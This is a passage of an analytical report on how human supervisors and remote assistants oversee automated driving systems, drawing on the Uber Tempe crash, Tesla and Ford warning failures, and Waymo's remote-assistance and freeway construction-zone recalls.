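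Independent evidence on partial automation is less favourable, though older. The NTSB cites an IIHS study of Nissans from 2017 to 2019 and BMWs from 2013 to 2017, in which cars with partial automation crashed no less often than similar cars with only crash-avoidance features.

Tesla's figures measure how well the software and the supervising driver do together, so they also don't refute the complaint about its warnings. If drivers caught every mistake without help, the crash rate would be very low even if the warnings were useless.

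A Tesla update that began rolling out in September 2026 allows FSD to take over from a human driver to avoid an imminent crash, and possibly when the driver is badly distracted or has switched FSD off by accident. Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving will now overtake manual driving to avoid disaster* (2026) points out that Tesla hasn't published how often it expects FSD to take over or how it will deal with false alarms. A false alarm could be worse than a needless chime because the car may swerve.

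### Successful warnings leave no record

NHTSA learns about many of these crashes from carmakers. A 2021 order from the agency requires them to report a crash if a Level 2 system was in use within the previous 30 seconds and the crash was serious enough, for example if an airbag went off or someone went to hospital. By December 2025, Tesla had reported 2,439 incidents, about 85% of the total, and Ford had reported 35.

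Those numbers can't be used to compare the two systems. Tesla's cars transmit crash data automatically, which is how Tesla learned of 83% of its cases, and its customers probably also drive many more miles with the automation on. Ford's data collection systems weren't designed to detect crashes. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later from a post on an owners' forum, and of the Philadelphia crash a month later when the NTSB called. Tesla's count may also be incomplete, since NHTSA believes problems with Tesla's data and labelling could have led it to under-report crashes in poor visibility.

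A report that a system was on doesn't mean that the system caused the crash. In July 2026, the NTSB found that a Tesla driver who crashed into a house in Texas, killing a 76-year-old woman, had pressed the accelerator all the way down and overridden the automation, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*. A warning about the car's confidence would not have addressed that. Outsiders often can't tell whether a system caused a crash or was merely on. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, found three more fatal crashes in federal records in November, but redactions limit what the public can learn about them.

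The most serious gap is that nobody files a report when a warning works. Suppose one detector warns drivers in time in 950 out of 1,000 dangerous situations, and another in only 10 out of 60. Each leaves 50 situations without a timely warning. If a fifth of those end in a crash, each detector will have ten such crashes on record, even though one works 95% of the time and the other 17%. Tesla's nine crashes show that its detector can fail in ordinary glare, fog and dust, but they are compatible with either success rate.

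Investigators can correctly identify why a warning failed without knowing how common the failure is. One well-recorded crash is enough to show that a 0.2-second glance resets a timer, and Ford can fix that without knowing how many drivers it has affected. But crash investigations alone are not enough to choose the threshold for an alert, because a change that would have prevented nine crashes might also produce thousands of false alarms.

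The NTSB has recommended that NHTSA require cars with partial automation to record driver alerts and system faults. These records would help explain future crashes, but a recorder that saves data only after a collision would not capture cases in which the driver took over in time. To measure how often drivers do so, carmakers would have to log every alert, what the driver did next and how far the car had driven with the automation on. NHTSA has asked Tesla for its monthly mileage in each driving mode, which would provide some of the mileage data needed.

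## Test drivers and remote operators

Companies that test self-driving cars or run driverless taxis own the cars and employ the people who supervise them, so they can record far more about those people than a carmaker can about private owners. They can also train them, limit their hours and watch them work. Uber had these advantages but had mostly not used them before its crash, the best-known one involving a test car.

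### Tempe, 2018

On the night of March 18, 2018, a Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental driving system hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself on a mapped test route, with one employee behind the wheel. According to the NTSB's final report, the system first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. At a steady 44 mph, the car would have been 110 metres away from her at that point. It would have needed about 32 metres to stop under hard braking (6 m/s²), leaving nearly 4 seconds to react before braking.

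The system didn't use that time because its label for Herzberg kept changing. It classified her first as a vehicle, then later as an unknown object and a bicyclist. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* explains that the software assumed a vehicle or bicycle would continue along the neighbouring lane and an unknown object would stay still. Whenever the label changed, the software also stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path. It therefore tracked her until the crash without correctly predicting where she was going.

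A confidence score for a single frame could have missed this problem, since each wrong label might have scored highly. Changes in the label over time were a better warning sign. An alert based on them could have reached the operator seconds earlier, but labels may also change often for harmless objects, so Uber would have had to check how many false alarms the alert caused.

Uber's system instead waited one second after detecting an emergency before it braked or alerted the operator, because the company was worried about braking for false alarms. If braking within the system's limits could still prevent a crash after that second, the car braked. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed down gently, because Uber hadn't designed it to brake hard just to make a crash less severe. In Tempe, the system recognized the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact and alerted the operator one second later,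 according to *Blind Spot*, a news item from DeepLearning.AI. The car was about 3.5 metres from Herzberg when the alert sounded. Uber had also deactivated Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking.

The operator had been streaming a television show on her phone, and she looked down from about 6 seconds to about 1 second before the crash. The NTSB found that an attentive operator could probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. It ruled out her experience and her knowledge of the system as factors, so more instruction about the software would probably not have helped. Uber had reduced the crew from two people to one. A camera filmed the operators, but the company rarely checked whether they followed its procedures.

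Those procedures required operators to keep their hands hovering over the wheel and a foot over the brake. But Uber expected them to take over in an emergency only if a collision was imminent, not because the system had misclassified something. So an operator who saw the labels changing on a screen might still have waited.

After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changed and to brake hard even when braking could only make a crash less forceful, not prevent it. Neither change requires an operator to predict anything. Uber also brought back the second operator and began monitoring operators' attention in real time.

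### How a driverless car asks for help

A driverless taxi's software can send a request for help to a remote worker. In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey asked seven US companies how this works.

The vehicle normally sends the request. Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, gives an unusual road closure as an example of when a truck might need human judgment (Interiano, 2026, *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*). Waymo's cars also send requests in some ambiguous situations where they could confidently proceed. Motional's robotaxis typically stop or slow to a very low speed when they need help.

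The company's software then finds a worker. At Waymo, it chooses someone who is free and certified for that kind of request. Waymo's workers don't watch particular cars for signs of trouble, and Tesla's can connect to a car only when the software assigns them a request.

What workers see varies by company. Motional's workers get images and data from the car's outside cameras and sensors, a description of the situation and the car's proposed plan. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, shows its workers the car's visual and audio data and its planned actions. None of the seven letters mentions showing workers a confidence score.

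Workers can usually answer a question, approve the car's plan or suggest another path, such as two lane changes to get around a blocked pick-up area. The car's software then decides whether the car can follow the advice safely. In an example from Waymo's letter to Markey, a car waited before taking a suggested path because a cyclist was about to cross it. Tesla's operators have more control. They can move the car a short distance forwards or backwards and, as a last resort, drive it at up to 10 mph. Waymo has a tool for moving a stopped car off a fast road at 2 mph, but as of February it had used it only in training.

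The car stays in control while it waits for a remote operator's answer, and Waymo says its cars usually resolve the question before anyone responds. If nobody responds, an Aurora truck is designed to do something safe, such as pull off the freeway. If a Motional car loses its connection, it moves to a safe position or stays in one.

Waymo says the average wait for an answer is "a matter of seconds". Little of that is signal delay, which has a one-way median of 150 milliseconds for US workers and 250 for those abroad. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, gives typical one-way delays of 100 to 140 milliseconds for May Mobility, 200 for Nuro, and 300 from car to worker for Motional. Aurora and Tesla didn't provide figures. The office cites research suggesting that a 300-millisecond delay can make remote driving dangerous, but when workers only advise the car,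 the time they need to understand the scene matters more. A car at 65 mph travels 145 metres in five seconds, so a remote worker can't prevent a crash with a stopped vehicle that the car detects too late, and Waymo doesn't expect them to.

### The right question and the wrong answer

A remote worker can also make a cautious car less safe. In January 2026, an empty Waymo in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up children. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus. There was no crash.

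All seven companies had assured Markey that their cars would ignore dangerous advice, and his office argues that this incident casts doubt on those assurances. The criticism is fair, because a car can reject a suggested path if it detects a cyclist there, but checking the answer to a question it couldn't resolve itself is much harder.

Koopman (2026) argues in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* that the important question is whether the robotaxi and its remote assistant are acceptably safe together. To measure that, a company would have to count both the assistant's wrong answers and the times the car should have requested help but didn't.

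### Seventy workers for 3,000 cars

In February 2026, about 70 remote workers were on duty at any time for Waymo's 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43 cars, according to Waymo (2026). About half of the workers were in the Philippines. Human Progress, a website about improvements in living standards, contrasts Waymo's ratio with the one in China, where regulators long required about one remote operator for every three cars. It cites Waymo's ratio as evidence that the cars handle the vast majority of situations alone.

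The ratio is weaker evidence than it looks because each request is short. If an answer takes 20 seconds, 70 people can give 12,600 answers an hour, or about one for every two miles Waymo's fleet was driving. The real number is probably much lower, but all seven companies refused to tell Markey how often their workers step in. Motional did disclose that unusual stationary obstacles had fallen from about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 to about 6%, which shows that its cars need help with different things now but doesn't show how often they need it.

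Because requests are short, a fleet can also use warning signals that would be intolerable on a private car's dashboard. The detector in the earlier example raised 3.6 false alarms per hour of driving. If all 3,000 cars were driving at once, they would produce 10,800 false alarms an hour, which 70 workers could just about handle at 20 seconds each. But only about one alarm in 1,000 would be real, and a worker who had just dismissed hundreds of false alarms could easily dismiss a real one too. A car travelling at speed might also reach the danger before anyone answered.

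### Driving into closed lanes

Remote workers can help only if the car contacts them or someone notices the problem another way. Waymo's freeway service, which began in November 2025, is a useful test of this. At the launch, a Waymo engineering director said that construction can be different on freeways (Baron, *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*).

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (NHTSA, 2026) describes 13 cases in which its cars entered freeway construction zones. In April, six cars in Phoenix drove past signs for closed ramps. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. A passenger in one of the May incidents described construction signs, lights and police in the distance, and said the car "sped up" (CBS News, *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered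 freeway construction zones*).

Waymo says the cars in the May incidents may have failed to recognize the construction zone, given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. In the first case, the software may not have registered any uncertainty, and methods for detecting unfamiliar scenes might have helped. In the second, it may have recognized the closure and still driven in. Another Waymo recall shows that a car can recognize a danger without responding properly. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covers cars that could detect a possibly impassable flooded lane on a higher-speed road and slow down, but not stop.

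In June, Waymo updated the software to recognize construction zones better and to slow down whenever it detected that the car might be in one. Slowing down lets the car respond to a possible construction zone even when it is not sure enough to stop. Waymo also gave remote workers more ways to help a car that had entered a construction zone, and took steps to identify planned closures in advance. Knowing about closures in advance is especially useful because it can keep a car away from one that its software would fail to recognize.

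After the changes, Waymo's cars had eight more incidents involving closed freeway lanes between October 1 and November 6, and another three on November 9, according to TecnoAndroid's *Waymo, doppio richiamo per 4.488 robotaxi*. On November 5, three cars entered an active closure on US 101 near Burlingame, California. The next day, a car tried to pass police vehicles that were holding back traffic in San Francisco. California's regulator banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on November 11, and the company suspended its freeway rides nationwide. It filed another recall on November 19 while still working on a remedy (The Straits Times, *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*). Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in the closed-lane incidents.

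The cars evidently didn't respond to the closures with enough caution, but that doesn't establish whether their software registered any uncertainty. The public accounts leave out whether any car requested help before entering, what a remote worker saw and answered, how long that took, and how many closures Waymo's cars handled correctly. Without this information, outsiders can't tell whether the main problem was perception, planning or the remote service.

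One car's mistake can also serve as a warning for others, even if the cars can't measure their own uncertainty. Cars with the same software are likely to make the same mistake, so if Waymo had identified the first of the three cars' entries near Burlingame quickly enough, it could have rerouted the other two.

### Employees compared with private drivers

| | Private Level 2 driver | Uber's test driver in Tempe | Waymo's remote worker |
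|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Often just the manual and experience | Company training and set procedures | Certification for each type of request, with retraining every six months |
| Cars supervised | One | One | None continuously; about 43 per worker on duty |
| Time available | 2.2 seconds in the stopped-car example | Nearly 4 seconds from first detection | Usually seconds, while the car stays in control |
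| Who must notice the problem | The driver | The test driver | Usually the car |

Remote workers get far more preparation than most car owners. Motional's training takes about 60 days and includes practice on a closed course. May Mobility's workers take a 10-minute break after every 75 minutes of work, which makes sense given Bainbridge's evidence on how quickly attention fades. Aurora's workers have 12-hour shifts, but answering occasional requests is a different job from watching one road continuously.

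Feedback may be an even greater advantage, since private drivers rarely get any after a takeover. May Mobility reviews its records for requests that workers could have handled better, turns them into training simulations and discusses them with the worker. In Chandrasekaran and colleagues' experiment, feedback helped people predict a model's errors more than explanations did.

Kelety (2026) reports in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* that Waymo is continuing its freeway tests with trained specialists at the wheel. These specialists have to notice mistakes that the software may not flag, so Waymo needs to monitor their attention as well as the cars' performance.

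### Testing what remote workers should see

In their letters, the companies describe how they train and assess remote workers, but they include no experiments on whether confidence scores or explanations improve the workers' decisions. The results from drivers may not apply to remote workers. A remote worker can look at a stopped car's surroundings for several seconds without steering, so an explanation that would distract a driver might be useful to the worker, though it might also persuade them to approve a bad plan.

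Waymo already uses recordings of real events in its training, which would make an experiment fairly easy. Workers could answer the same requests with the camera images alone, with the car's confidence added, or with an explanation added. The recordings should include cases where the software was wrong but had high confidence, and the researchers should count dangerous approvals separately from needless refusals.

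A second test could measure whether workers can predict failures. They would watch recordings of cars approaching a construction zone, with or without the car's confidence and planned path displayed, and say whether the car was about to enter a closed lane. Some recordings should show cars that entered the closed lane without asking for help, and many more should show cars that handled the closure correctly.
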